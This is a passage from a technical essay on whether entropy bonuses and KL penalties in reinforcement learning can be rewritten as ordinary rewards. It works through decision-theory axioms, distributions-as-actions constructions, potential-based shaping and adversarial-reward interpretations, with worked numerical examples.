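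In 1989 another economist, Mark Machina, recast the example with a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to either. An agent with an entropy bonus has the same kind of preference when two actions are equally good, and it's hard to see the mother as irrational.

Machina used the example to answer the standard complaint that preferences like the mother's become inconsistent over time. Suppose the coin lands in Abigail's favour and Benjamin points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, so she ought to toss again. By that reasoning, whichever child lost could always ask for another toss, and nobody would ever get the treat. Machina answers that the mother will tell Benjamin he has had his chance, because the risk he ran still counts even though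 it is over.

Bowling and colleagues discuss an axiom they call sequential consistency, under which your preference between two ways of continuing a history shouldn't depend on whether that history was certain or only one of several that might have happened. Independence implies this axiom. They grant that someone may reject independence, but they think sequential consistency is much harder to give up.

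The mother's preferences violate sequential consistency. If the coin had been certain to land in Abigail's favour, the mother would want a fair toss afterwards, but she doesn't want another toss after a fair one. An entropy bonus satisfies sequential consistency, because the bonus earned after a given history depends only on the action probabilities after that history, and the chance of reaching the history scales both continuations equally.

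The entropy bonus is also a poor model of what the mother wants. If a later step lets the agent keep the result of the toss or toss again, the bonus rewards randomising at that step too, so the agent tosses again whenever it can, while the mother wants one fair toss. Her example is a good defence of some preferences that violate independence, but the standard entropy bonus isn't a preference for fairness.

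A defender of rewards can also try to keep the independence axiom by describing the outcomes more fully. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her", since the second is unfair to Benjamin. If any outcome that follows a fair toss has a utility of 1, and any outcome where the mother simply picks a child has a utility of 0, then the toss has an expected utility of 1 and picking either child outright has 0. The mother is therefore maximising expected utility when she tosses the coin. The same approach works for an entropy bonus if the description of each step includes the probabilities with which the agent chose, which becomes precise when those probabilities are themselves the action. Bowling and colleagues leave some room for this, because in one version of their theorem the preferences belong to the designer,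 who may observe more than the agent does.

The obvious worry is that redescribing outcomes can make any preferences satisfy the axioms. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to chocolate, and chocolate to an apple, which violates transitivity. The cycle disappears if "an apple when I could have had a banana" and "an apple when I could have had chocolate" count as different outcomes, and likewise for the banana and the chocolate, because no outcome then appears in two comparisons. If every redescription is allowed, the axioms exclude nothing, and we learn little about goals from a theorem about which preferences satisfy them.

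The philosopher John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Plausibly, unfairness to a child is such a difference and the other contents of the fruit bowl are not. This seems the right kind of restriction, but it requires somebody to decide whether randomness is worth caring about before applying the axioms. The axioms alone therefore can't determine whether an entropy bonus is a legitimate goal.

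Including the odds in the description of an outcome also creates a technical problem. The axioms apply to every distribution over outcomes, including the one in which "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is certain. But a toss that is certain to land in Abigail's favour isn't fair, so the theorem requires preferences over prospects that can't exist.

### What a regulariser costs in reward

The argument that regularisers are a means to an end doesn't need any of these axioms. A designer who cares only about reward needs to know how much reward regularisation loses, and this loss has a simple upper bound.

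Let π* be the best policy without an entropy bonus and π_τ the best policy with one. Write J for expected return, as before, and L for the discounted expected sum of the policy's entropies along a run. Since π_τ is the best policy under the regularised objective,

J(π_τ) + τ L(π_τ) ≥ J(π*) + τ L(π*)

With |A| actions, the entropy in any state lies between 0 and ln|A|. So L lies between 0 and ln|A| × (1 + γ + γ² + …), which is ln|A|/(1 − γ). Replacing L(π*) by its smallest possible value and L(π_τ) by its largest gives

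J(π*) − J(π_τ) ≤ τ ln|A| / (1 − γ)

With 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.01 × 1.386 / 0.1 = 0.139. If rewards run from 0 to 1, returns can be as high as 10, so the loss is at most 1.4 per cent of the range of returns. At τ = 0.001 the bound is 0.0139, and it goes to zero as τ does. The actual loss can be much smaller than the bound. In the earlier choice between rewards of 1 and 0, at τ = 0.1, the bound is 0.069 and the actual loss is about 0.000045.

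The same reasoning applies to the ranking of policies. This matters because Subramani and colleagues judge objectives by how they order all policies, so a defence of rewards that covers only the optimum doesn't answer them. In the example with the 0.139 limit, the bonus can't raise any policy's value by more than 0.139, so two policies whose expected returns differ by more than that stay in the same order. At a low temperature, the regulariser can reorder only policies whose expected returns are close.

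There is also a more positive reason to doubt that an entropy bonus is part of anyone's goal. In the earlier choice between rewards of 1 and 0 with τ = 1, the best policy takes the better action with probability 0.731. If we add a third action that does exactly what the worse one does, the possible outcomes stay the same, but the probability of the better action falls to e/(e + 2) = 0.576, because the bonus is larger when probability is spread over more actions. It would be strange for a goal to depend on how many actions do the same thing.

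This objection is weaker against a KL penalty. If the reference policy gives the better action probability 0.5 and splits the other half between the two identical buttons, the best policy again chooses the better action with probability 0.731. But the designer then has to choose the reference policy with some care, and it starts to look more like a statement of what the designer wants.

### Form and meaning

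Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, borrow a distinction between form and meaning from linguistics that is useful for describing the disagreement. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" have different forms but the same meaning. In their account, a reward function is the form of a goal, and its meaning is the preference over policies that it induces, so a reward of 7 has no meaning on its own.

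Some changes to a reward function's form do not change its meaning. Reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress, can be one of them. Abel and Ho give the example of someone training for a marathon who rewards any improvement on the previous day's time. Without a matching penalty for getting slower, the best plan is to alternate forever between getting slower and getting faster. If the added rewards have the right form, they cancel over an episode except for a term fixed by the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

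An entropy bonus changes the ranking of policies at every positive temperature wherever the agent has a real choice, so a defender of rewards cannot strictly treat the regulariser as another harmless change of form. But Abel and Ho also speak of representations that induce "roughly the same policy ordering", and the bound measures how rough the match is. By that looser standard, an entropy bonus with a small enough weight means nearly the same as the reward alone, and may be easier to optimise.

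Their paper doesn't settle the larger question, and their table of goal languages has no row for regularised objectives. They leave open which axioms goals should obey, and whether to start from rewards or from preferences. I think much of the disagreement comes from this choice of starting point.

 

The regulariser looks like an addition to an already complete goal if one starts from rewards, but someone who starts from preferences over policies can treat a preference for random policies as a goal like any other, unless an argument for the independence axiom rules it out. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is closer to the second view, since it lists the reward hypothesis among three implicit assumptions that the field should relax.

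### When the weight stays positive

The bound is small only if τ is small compared with the differences in reward that matter. For example, a single state might have four actions, one with a reward of 0.016 per step and the others with none. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.01 again, always taking the best action gives a return of 0.16. The optimal regularised policy takes it only 62 per cent of the time and gets a return of 0.10. The loss of 0.06 is well within the bound of 0.139, but it is more than a third of the available return.

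If a designer keeps the regularisation weight τ fixed throughout training, the agent goes on randomising, and it becomes harder to maintain that the regulariser was only an aid to training. Lowering τ towards zero during training avoids this problem. The most important case of a fixed weight is the KL penalty in language-model training, which often stays at full strength throughout.

The argument also fails when the designer wants the randomness. In rock, paper, scissors, a player needs to be unpredictable against an opponent who adapts. In the cliff experiment by Massiani and colleagues, lowering the temperature to zero would recover the lost reward but remove the safety margin at the edge.

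A defender of rewards can fairly reply that, in the cliff example, the designer presumably wants the agent not to fall when its movements are noisy. If so, the designer can add the noise to the model of the environment and a penalty for falling to the reward, and an ordinary reward can then favour the wider path. This works if the designer knows roughly what the noise will be like, but it doesn't help Machina's mother, who wants both children to have a chance at the treat, whichever of them gets it.

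## The case for redefining the action or the reward's inputs

The proof that no standard reward can replace an entropy bonus assumes that the agent's actions are not redefined and that the reward depends only on the state, the action and the next state. A reward function can replace the bonus if the designer either treats the agent's whole set of action probabilities as its action or lets the reward for an action depend on how likely the agent was to take it.

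### Choosing a distribution

Suppose that at each step the agent announces a distribution μ over the old actions, and the environment draws the actual action from μ. The agent's new action is μ itself. If the old reward is r(s,a), the new reward and transition probabilities are

r̄(s,μ) = Σₐ μ(a) r(s,a) − τ F(μ)

P̄(s′|s,μ) = Σₐ μ(a) P(s′|s,a)

This is an ordinary MDP. The next state depends only on s and μ, and r̄ assigns each pair (s,μ) one number, whatever the agent does in other states. A stationary policy in the old MDP assigns one distribution to each state, so it corresponds to a deterministic policy in the new one. The two policies visit the same states equally often, and the new reward is the old expected reward minus the regulariser. Every policy therefore keeps its regularised value, so the ordering of policies doesn't change, including which ones are best. The formula for r̄ doesn't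 contain the transition probabilities, so the same replacement works in environments with different transition probabilities.

In the running example, the new action is the number p and its reward is p + H(p), so the best action is p = 0.731.

This is consistent with the proof, because announcing p = 0.5 is now a single action rather than a mixture of two others. The mixture argument still applies to the new actions. Suppose the agent privately tosses a fair coin and announces p = 1 on heads and p = 0 on tails. It earns the average of 1 and 0, which is 0.5. If the agent instead announces p = 0.5 and leaves the toss to the environment, it takes each of the old actions just as often but earns 1.193.

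Letting an agent choose distributions over actions doesn't by itself give it a reason to randomise. *Policy and Value Iteration for Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Control* (2026) points out that in continuous-time control, if some action has the lowest cost, a distribution that puts all its probability on that action is also optimal. The preference for spreading probability comes entirely from the entropy term.

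The difficulty can also recur when the action is already a distribution. *A Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Framework for Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) deals with models that generate text by filling in masked positions. The action is a vector of token probabilities for each position, and the policy chooses these vectors at random before the model draws tokens from them. A reward on the vectors couldn't express a bonus for randomness in choosing them, so a designer who wanted that bonus would have to redefine the action again, as a distribution over the vectors.

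### What the new action costs

He, Mahmood and White (2025), in *Distributions as Actions*, turn the construction into a learning method. Their agent outputs the parameters of a distribution, such as a mean and a variance, and the environment samples from that distribution. They prove that the value of every policy is unchanged. In an appendix, they note that adding the entropy to the new reward gives the usual entropy-regularised objective. At about the same time, Todorov (2025), in *Equivalence of stochastic and deterministic policy gradients*, proved that any MDP with a random policy has an equivalent MDP with a deterministic policy, in which the actions are the parameters of the original policy's distribution.

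I find it hard to object to moving the sampling step into the environment. Silver and colleagues, who defend rewards, count only the decision-making part as the agent, and a random-number generator makes no decisions. But Subramani and colleagues compare objectives within one environment, with its actions held fixed, so this construction doesn't contradict their theorem. It addresses whether a different MDP has a standard reward that expresses the same objective.

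The new MDP has infinitely many actions even if the original had only two. He et al. want this because a continuous action set lets one algorithm handle many kinds of problem. They tested their algorithm on 20 continuous-control tasks, nine discrete-action tasks and seven tasks that combine both kinds of action, and it generally matched or beat the methods they compared it with.

Treating a distribution as the action makes estimation harder, since the agent has to judge distributions it has never tried. He and his colleagues deal with this by looking at which action the environment drew and also updating the estimates for distributions between the one the agent announced and the one that always picks that action. They chose this method because an ordinary MDP always has a best policy that takes a single action in each state. An entropy bonus undermines that reasoning, because the best distribution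 then gives every action some probability. They suggest adding entropy as an extension but don't test it.

A second drawback is that the reward now depends on how the agent chose as well as on what happened. Suppose two agents in the running example both take the first action. The one that was certain to take it earns 1, and the one that gave it a probability of 0.5 earns 1 + 0.693 = 1.693. An observer who sees only states and actions can't compute either reward.

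The observer could estimate the probabilities from repeated choices, but this takes a lot of data. After 100 choices by an agent with p = 0.731, the estimate of p is typically off by about 0.04, and so is the estimate of the entropy. This matters mainly to someone trying to infer a person's goals from their behaviour, since someone training a program can read the probabilities directly.

Another worry is that the construction is too permissive. Once the distribution μ is the action, a designer can reward any property of it, such as giving one of the original actions a probability of exactly one third. So being able to write an entropy bonus as a reward on distributions is no evidence that the bonus is a sensible goal. Redescribing outcomes to save the independence axiom raised the same worry.

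Still, the construction doesn't make every objective expressible. Suppose the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, chooses once, and the designer wants it to use the same p in both states, whatever p is. A one-step reward scores each state's distribution separately. If p = 0.2 in both states is optimal, and so is p = 0.8 in both, then 0.2 in one state and 0.8 in the other must be optimal too. The construction does work for regularisers that add up state by state, as the entropy bonus and the KL penalty do.

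### Paying more for less likely actions

The other repair keeps the old actions and pays the agent

r(s,a) − τ ln π(a|s)

for taking action a in state s, where π is its current policy. The less likely the action was, the larger the bonus. This is the policy-dependent reward mentioned earlier, which gives every policy the right value but isn't a standard reward. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, train language models on a length-adjusted version of this reward.

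For a single update, though, the agent can treat this reward as a standard one. Policy gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters θ in the direction that raises its expected return fastest. The policy gradient theorem gives that direction for a standard reward:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇ ln π(aₜ|sₜ) Q(sₜ,aₜ) ]

Here Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking a in s and then following the current policy, and ∇ is the rate of change with respect to θ.

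If the reward contains −τ ln π, changing θ has two effects. It changes which actions the agent takes, which the theorem covers if Q includes the bonus. It also changes the bonus itself, which adds −τ ∇ ln π(a|s) at each step. But the average of that extra term in any state is zero:

Σₐ π(a|s) ∇ ln π(a|s) = Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to one, so any changes to them sum to zero. The designer can therefore compute the bonus from the current policy, treat the bonus as fixed, and still get the exact gradient of the regularised objective. *HAEPO* (2025) uses the same cancellation to drop a constant from a KL gradient.

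*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) calls the two parts of the gradient the score-function derivative, which corresponds to adding the term to the reward, and the path-wise derivative, which comes from differentiating the term itself. For a log-probability bonus, the path-wise derivative averages to zero, so computing only that part would not push the policy towards randomness on average.

In the running example, the fixed payments depend on the policy that the designer uses to set them.

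| p when the designer sets the bonus | First action pays | Second action pays | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.693 | 0.693 | 1.000 |
| 0.731 | 1.313 | 1.313 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.105 | 2.303 | −1.197 |

The last column is the slope of p + H(p) at each p. The agent should take the first action more often when p is 0.5, less often when p is 0.9, and should leave p unchanged at 0.731.

With the bonus fixed, the expected return is a straight line in p, tangent to the regularised curve at the current policy, so it approximates the curve well only for small changes in p. If the designer computes the bonus at p = 0.5 and then lets the agent optimise fully, the agent moves to p = 1 and its regularised value falls from 1.193 to 1. If the bonus is computed at p = 0.9, the agent ends up always taking the second action, with a regularised value of 0. The designer therefore has to recompute the bonus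 as the policy changes.

### The form of the bonus matters

Adding the entropy itself to the reward, as r(s,a) + τH(π(·|s)), matches the regularised objective on average for every policy, but the entropy is the same whichever action the agent takes. If the designer holds it fixed in a one-step problem, it raises both actions' rewards equally and has no effect on the gradient. The first action's reward is always higher by 1, so the agent learns to take that action every time.

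*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of failure in decision processes where rewards and transitions can depend on the policy as well as on the action. "Newcomblike" refers to Newcomb's problem, in which someone has predicted your choice and filled a box accordingly. In some of these processes, every optimal policy randomises.

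Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if each action it takes is a best action given that the agent follows that policy. Many learning methods estimate the value of each action and increasingly favour the best one. They prove that if such a method settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) includes an example that is in effect the running example with a quadratic penalty instead of an entropy bonus. Both actions give a reward of −100(p − ½)², and the first gives 1 more. The best policy has p = 0.505, but the first action is better by 1 at any p, so a learner of this kind can't settle on the best policy. The log-probability form avoids the problem because both actions give the same reward at the softmax optimum. The paper concludes more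 generally from these failures that agents in such environments should evaluate whole policies more directly.

He and colleagues can safely put the entropy itself into the reward because their agent estimates the value of each distribution over actions. It can learn that choosing between two actions with a fair coin gets more reward than always choosing one of them. An agent that estimates values only for the individual original actions can't represent this difference.

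### Why the bonus can't be frozen for good

One way to turn the policy-dependent bonus into a standard reward is to compute it from the best policy π* and then hold it fixed. The resulting reward depends only on s and a, but every policy has the same expected return under it.

Let V*(s) be the highest regularised value available from state s. By the softmax rule, τ ln π*(a|s) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s), where Q* solves the soft Bellman equation and equals r(s,a) + γE[V*(s′)]. Substituting this into the payment makes the original reward cancel:

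r(s,a) − τ ln π*(a|s) = V*(s) − γ E[V*(s′)]

The return is the discounted sum of these rewards over a run. On average, the first step contributes V*(s₀) − γV*(s₁), the second contributes γV*(s₁) − γ²V*(s₂), and so on. Everything cancels except V*(s₀), so every policy has the same expected return from a given starting state. In the running example, the episode ends after one choice, and both actions give a reward of V* = 1.313.

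This also happens, less obviously, when the agent can put off a decision. In the stay-or-leave example with γ = 0.9, an entropy bonus with τ = 0.1 makes the best policy leave with probability 0.648 at each step, and V* is 1.043. The frozen reward is 1.043 for leaving and 0.1 × 1.043 = 0.1043 for staying. Leaving at once therefore earns 1.043, and staying forever earns 0.1043/(1 − 0.9), which is also 1.043.

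The frozen reward is a case of potential-based shaping, a method that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced for giving a learner extra rewards without changing which policies are best. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. These additions cancel along a run in the same way and leave only −Φ(s₀), which the policy can't affect. Ng and colleagues also prove a converse: apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, any other change may make a worse policy look best in some MDP, unless one assumes more about the environment.

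Setting Φ = −V* gives the shaping reward V*(s) − γV*(s′), whose average over next states is the frozen reward. Freezing the bonus at the optimum therefore leaves a reward of zero plus shaping, which makes all policies equally good. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) proves that a Q-learning agent with shaping rewards chooses actions in the same way as an agent without them whose initial value estimates are higher by Φ, provided both have the same experience. Any preferences a learner showed while training on the frozen reward would therefore come from its initial estimates.

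In a deterministic environment with a finite horizon and no discounting, the cancellation holds for every run, not just on average. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) uses this to show that the best policy under an entropy bonus of weight 1 produces each complete run with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. A run with more reward is more likely, which makes its entropy bonus smaller by exactly the amount of the extra reward.

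The same holds for a KL penalty. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, shows that in a single choice with penalty weight β, the reward minus β ln[π*(a)/π₀(a)] is the same constant c for every action a. The regularised value of any policy π is then

c − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The same is true of the running example with its entropy bonus. There c = 1.313 and the coin flip's divergence from the best policy is 0.120, so the coin flip's value is 1.313 − 0.120 = 1.193. Freezing the bonus at the optimum keeps c but removes the divergence, which is the only term that differs between policies.

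The equal-payoff condition is still useful for testing whether a policy is optimal. Zhang trains a policy by least squares to satisfy it. In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) use it to verify that policies are optimal in a grid world, and connect it to a game against an opponent who chooses the reward.

To work as a permanent reward, the bonus must change with the agent's probabilities. If the agent outputs a distribution μ and the environment samples a from it, −τ ln μ(a) meets this requirement without referring to a policy, because μ is part of the action. He et al. suggest this expression as a sampled estimate when the entropy is hard to compute.

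## The case for a reward chosen by an opponent

A bonus of −τ ln π(a|s) has to change whenever the policy does, but an imagined opponent can change it instead of the designer. The opponent looks at the agent's policy and picks, from a fixed list of standard rewards, the one under which that policy does worst. With the right list, each policy's worst return equals its regularised value.

### Entropy as a minimum

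Let q be a rule that gives a probability q(a|s) to each action in each state, as a policy does. The cross-entropy of π and q in state s is

−Σₐ π(a|s) ln q(a|s)

This is the formula for the entropy of π with q inside the logarithm. It exceeds the entropy by exactly the KL divergence:

−Σₐ π(a|s) ln q(a|s) = H(π(·|s)) + KL(π(·|s) ‖ q(·|s))

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q and π agree. So the entropy of π is the smallest cross-entropy that any q can give.

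Now suppose the opponent picks q, and the agent gets

r(s,a) − τ ln q(a|s)

for taking action a in state s. Once q is fixed, this is a standard reward. A policy's expected return under it is the policy's regularised value, plus τ times the discounted sum of the divergences along the run. The opponent can bring that extra term to zero in every state at once by setting q equal to π. Therefore

Jτ(π) = min over q of E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − τ ln q(aₜ|sₜ) ) ]

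(If the policy never takes some action, setting q equal to π would make that action's reward infinite. An opponent limited to finite rewards can get as close to the minimum as it likes without reaching it.)

The transition probabilities don't appear in the opponent's list. The same list therefore works in every environment with the same states and actions.

### The two-action game

In the running example with τ = 1, the opponent chooses only q, the probability it gives to the first action, and the rewards become 1 − ln q and −ln(1 − q). The table gives the expected return of four policies for three values of q, and each policy's lowest expected return over all values of q.

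| Policy | q = 0.5 | q = 0.731 | q = 0.9 | Lowest over all q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action (p = 1) | 1.693 | 1.313 | 1.105 | 1 |
| Softmax optimum (p = 0.731) | 1.424 | 1.313 | 1.427 | 1.313 |
| Fair coin (p = 0.5) | 1.193 | 1.313 | 1.704 | 1.193 |
| Always the second action (p = 0) | 0.693 | 1.313 | 2.303 | 0 |

The last column contains the regularised values. Each other column uses a bonus fixed at q, so its entries lie on the tangent to the regularised curve at p = q. The curve is the lower edge of all these tangents.

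An agent that expects the worst should choose p = 0.731, which has the highest entry in the last column. The opponent then chooses q = 0.731, and both actions have a reward of 1.313. Neither side can gain by changing its choice alone, so this is an equilibrium. If the reward stayed fixed there, every policy would have the same return, as with the bonus frozen at the optimum. The agent prefers 0.731 because the opponent would respond to any other policy. If the agent moved to p = 0.9, the opponent would move to q = 0.9, and the agent's return would fall to 1.225.

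The value of the game is the same if the opponent chooses first. The agent then takes the action with the higher reward and gets a return of 1.693 at q = 0.5 and 2.303 at q = 0.9. The opponent does best by making the two rewards equal, which again gives 1.313.

Randomising, however, helps the agent only if the opponent knows the probability of each action but not which one the agent will take. If the opponent saw the agent take the first action, it could set q close to 1 and add almost nothing to the reward. Without the bonus, the agent would do best by always taking the first action.

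### Which rewards the opponent can choose

Write y(s,a) for the amount by which the opponent changes the reward of action a in state s. For an entropy bonus, y(s,a) = −τ ln q(a|s), which is never negative because a probability is at most 1. The opponent can therefore only raise rewards. Since the probabilities q(a|s) sum to one, the changes satisfy

Σₐ exp(−y(s,a)/τ) = 1

The list can also include larger raises, for which the sum is below 1, because the opponent would never choose them. It can't include the original reward, because leaving every reward unchanged gives a sum of K, where K is the number of actions. An opponent who raises all the rewards equally has to raise each one by τ ln K.

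Brekelmans and colleagues point out that this qualifies the claim that entropy makes a policy robust. Under every reward in the opponent's set, a policy's return is at least its regularised value. For an entropy bonus, this guarantee covers rewards higher than the ones the designer wrote down, though a designer would usually want protection against lower ones.

They get a more useful guarantee from a KL penalty. With weight β and reference policy π₀, the opponent's set is

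Σₐ π₀(a|s) exp(−y(s,a)/β) ≤ 1

Leaving the reward unchanged now gives a sum of exactly 1, so the original reward is in the set. The opponent can also lower the reward of some actions if it raises others in the same state. In the running example, with β = 1 and a reference policy that picks both actions equally often, the opponent cuts the first action's reward by 0.380 and raises the second's by 0.620, so the equilibrium reward is 0.620 for each action.

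These two regularisers rank policies the same when the reference policy is uniform. The sets differ only by a constant, τ ln K, and the guaranteed return differs by the same constant at each step. In the example, one guarantee is 1.313 under raised rewards and the other is 0.620 under rewards that are all 0.693 lower. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the opponent an additional budget ε, which lowers every policy's value by a further constant. So a ranking of policies doesn't determine which changes in reward the best policy is robust to. That also depends on the minimum return being guaranteed.

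The constant matters when the weight changes. Under a KL penalty, a larger β gives the opponent a larger set of rewards to choose from. When β is close to zero, the opponent can hardly lower any reward, and when β is very large, it can make almost any change that doesn't lower the reference policy's average reward. The entropy set, by contrast, moves away from the original reward as τ grows. Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine argue that a stronger entropy bonus may make a policy less robust, a puzzling conclusion that Brekelmans and colleagues attribute to this shift. With the KL set, more regularisation means more robustness, as one would expect.

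In 2022 Brekelmans and colleagues also computed the opponent's choices in a small grid world, where the agent gets 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the square to the left of the pill, the opponent lowers the reward for moving right, towards the pill, and raises the reward for moving up or down, towards the water. When they weakened the regulariser, the policy became nearly deterministic and the opponent cut the reward by less. The example illustrates the theory but doesn't test it, because they didn't run the policies under changed rewards.

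### From entropy to any convex regulariser

The same construction works for other regularisers, with the help of the convex conjugate. For a regulariser F with weight τ, the conjugate is a function of a list of numbers x(a), one for each action:

G(x) = max over μ of [ Σₐ μ(a) x(a) − τF(μ) ]

Here μ ranges over probability distributions on the actions. If the numbers x(a) are rewards, G(x) is the best value in a one-step regularised problem. With an entropy bonus, G(x) is the smoothed maximum, τ ln Σₐ exp(x(a)/τ).

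If F is convex and continuous, taking the conjugate a second time gives back the regulariser:

τF(μ) = max over x of [ Σₐ μ(a) x(a) − G(x) ]

In geometrical terms, a bowl-shaped curve is the upper edge of its tangent lines. Adding a constant c to every x(a) raises both terms in the bracket by c, so it leaves their difference alone. It is therefore enough to look at lists with G(x) = 0. Including those with G(x) < 0 does no harm, since they never give a larger sum. Writing y for −x gives

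Σₐ μ(a) r(s,a) − τF(μ) = min over y with G(−y) ≤ 0 of Σₐ μ(a) [ r(s,a) + y(a) ]

The left side is the regularised reward in state s, and the right side is the worst case over a fixed set of ordinary rewards. Substituting the smoothed maximum for G gives the entropy set again. The opponent chooses separately in each state, so it can make the worst choice in every state at once. The equality therefore extends from single steps to whole runs.

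Jiralerspong, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for convex regularisers in general and call the result a Fenchel-robust MDP. Their reward sets don't depend on the policy, which is necessary if the opponent is to choose from standard rewards fixed in advance.

An opponent can't produce a value curve that bends upwards, because the lower edge of a collection of straight lines never does. Subramani and colleagues' printed example penalises entropy, which makes its value curve bend upwards, so no opponent can produce it. A helper could produce it by choosing the reward under which the policy does best. If F is convex in some places and concave in others, neither an opponent nor a helper is enough.

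With some regularisers, the opponent doesn't make the agent indifferent. Tsallis entropy, for example, adds τp(1 − p) to the value of a choice between two actions. In the running example with τ = 0.5, the best policy is to take the first action every time. One of the opponent's best replies is a reward of 1 for the first action and 0.5 for the second, which makes the first action strictly better. This single member of the set gives the same best policy as the regularised objective, and even the same ranking of policies. But the original rewards of 1 and 0 do so as well, so the opponent isn't needed here.

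### When the opponent moves first

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove a version for any objective that is a concave function of the occupancies, including objectives about which states the agent visits. They let the opponent choose any reward r′ at a price that rises as r′ moves away from the original:

best regularised value = min over r′ of [ best return under r′ + price of r′ ]

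They also prove that the best regularised policy is optimal for the opponent's chosen reward. They find this striking because it means that someone who adds a regulariser for other reasons still gets a policy that is optimal for some ordinary reward. For an entropy bonus, this does not reverse the negative result. The opponent's reward then has the same form as the frozen bonus, so the regularised policy is optimal for it only because every policy is.

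Their experiments, which are now mainly of historical interest, used soft actor-critic, a training algorithm with an entropy bonus. In the first, the agent had to swing a pendulum upright. They added a random amount, averaging 5, to the training reward whenever the true reward was −5 or lower. They then tested the agent on the true reward over 1,000 episodes. Some entropy bonus gave better results than none, but a weight of 1 was too much. In the second, the agent controlled a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, and they added about 3 whenever the true reward was zero or negative. The bonus helped again, but a weight of 2.5 made the results worse.

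The theorem doesn't explain these results very well. The pendulum's reward depends almost entirely on its angle and speed, so changing the training reward back to the true one requires cutting the reward of every action in a state by about 5. At a weight of 1, the formula sets the opponent's penalty for this change at e⁵ − 1, or about 147. The pendulum's rewards never fall below about −16, so a guarantee that allows for a loss of 147 is uninformative. The entropy bonus may have helped for another reason, such as better exploration.

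### Starting from doubts about the reward

A designer can also start with a set of plausible rewards and derive the regulariser from it. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) does this for robust MDPs, in which the reward or the transition probabilities can be anything in a given set and the agent maximises its worst-case return. If only the reward is uncertain and the set allows separate changes in each state, the worst-case return equals the ordinary return minus a regulariser. In each state, the regulariser is the largest drop in expected reward that the set allows.

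For example, suppose the error in a state's rewards, treated as a vector with one entry for each action, has length at most α. The opponent does most damage by pointing the error directly against the action probabilities, and the regulariser is

α √( Σₐ π(a|s)² )

It is smallest when the agent gives every action the same probability. In the choice between rewards of 1 and 0 with α = 2, the best policy takes the first action with probability 0.689 and has a worst-case value of −0.823, compared with −1 for always taking the first action. With α = 1 or less, always taking the first action is best. Under this regulariser, the agent randomises only if the possible error is larger than the difference between the two rewards, whereas with an entropy bonus it randomises at every positive temperature.

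Someone who actually doubts the reward can save a lot of computing time by using the equivalent regulariser instead of solving the opponent's problem at each update. Derman and colleagues compared the two methods in 2021 on a 5 × 5 grid, allowing errors in both the rewards and the transitions. Evaluating one policy took 54.8 seconds by solving the opponent's problem and 0.02 seconds with the regulariser, and both gave the same value. Finding the best policy took 118.6 seconds with the first method and 0.03 seconds with the second. Their 2023 version of the paper extends the approach from planning in a known environment to learning from experience.

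Their treatment of entropy itself is less satisfying. They recover the entropy bonus by requiring the opponent to raise the reward of each action by at least −ln π(a|s), so the set of allowed rewards changes with the policy. The worst choice in that set is the policy-dependent bonus. If the set can depend on the policy, any regulariser can be written this way, convex or not, because a designer can make the set contain only r(s,a) − τF(π(·|s)). The sets that Jiralerspong and colleagues use avoid this problem.

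Jiralerspong and colleagues apply the idea to searching for useful proteins and DNA sequences. A trained model predicts how good each candidate is, and its predictions may be wrong. The agent builds a candidate one piece at a time, so the researchers divide the possible error among the steps. An entropy bonus suits this uncertainty poorly because it requires the opponent to raise rewards at every step. For a protein with 237 positions and 20 possible amino acids at each, and a temperature of 1, an opponent who treats all sequences alike must add 237 × ln 20, or about 710, to the reward of each sequence.

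They therefore combine the entropy bonus with a KL penalty, whose reference policy favours the actions the agent currently values most. In their largest test, the agent had to design variants of a fluorescent protein that a model predicted would be bright. They scored each method by the average predicted brightness of its best candidates, counting only those that were sufficiently different. Over 15 runs, the average was 2.44 with the entropy bonus alone, 2.05 with the KL penalty alone and 2.95 with both, when the KL penalty had a quarter of the weight. A generative flow network, which samples candidates in proportion to the exponential of their reward, got 1.90.

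This is good evidence that the mixture searches well, but not that it is robust to the predictive model's mistakes, because the same model supplied both the training reward and the scores. To test robustness, someone would have to make and measure the proteins, or at least score them with a separate model.

### Doubts about the transitions

An opponent who chooses the transition probabilities instead of the reward can't reproduce the effect of a regulariser in the same way. Ashlag and colleagues prove that no set of transition probabilities gives a worst-case return equal to the ordinary return plus a regulariser, if the regulariser depends only on the policy and the original transition probabilities and isn't always zero.

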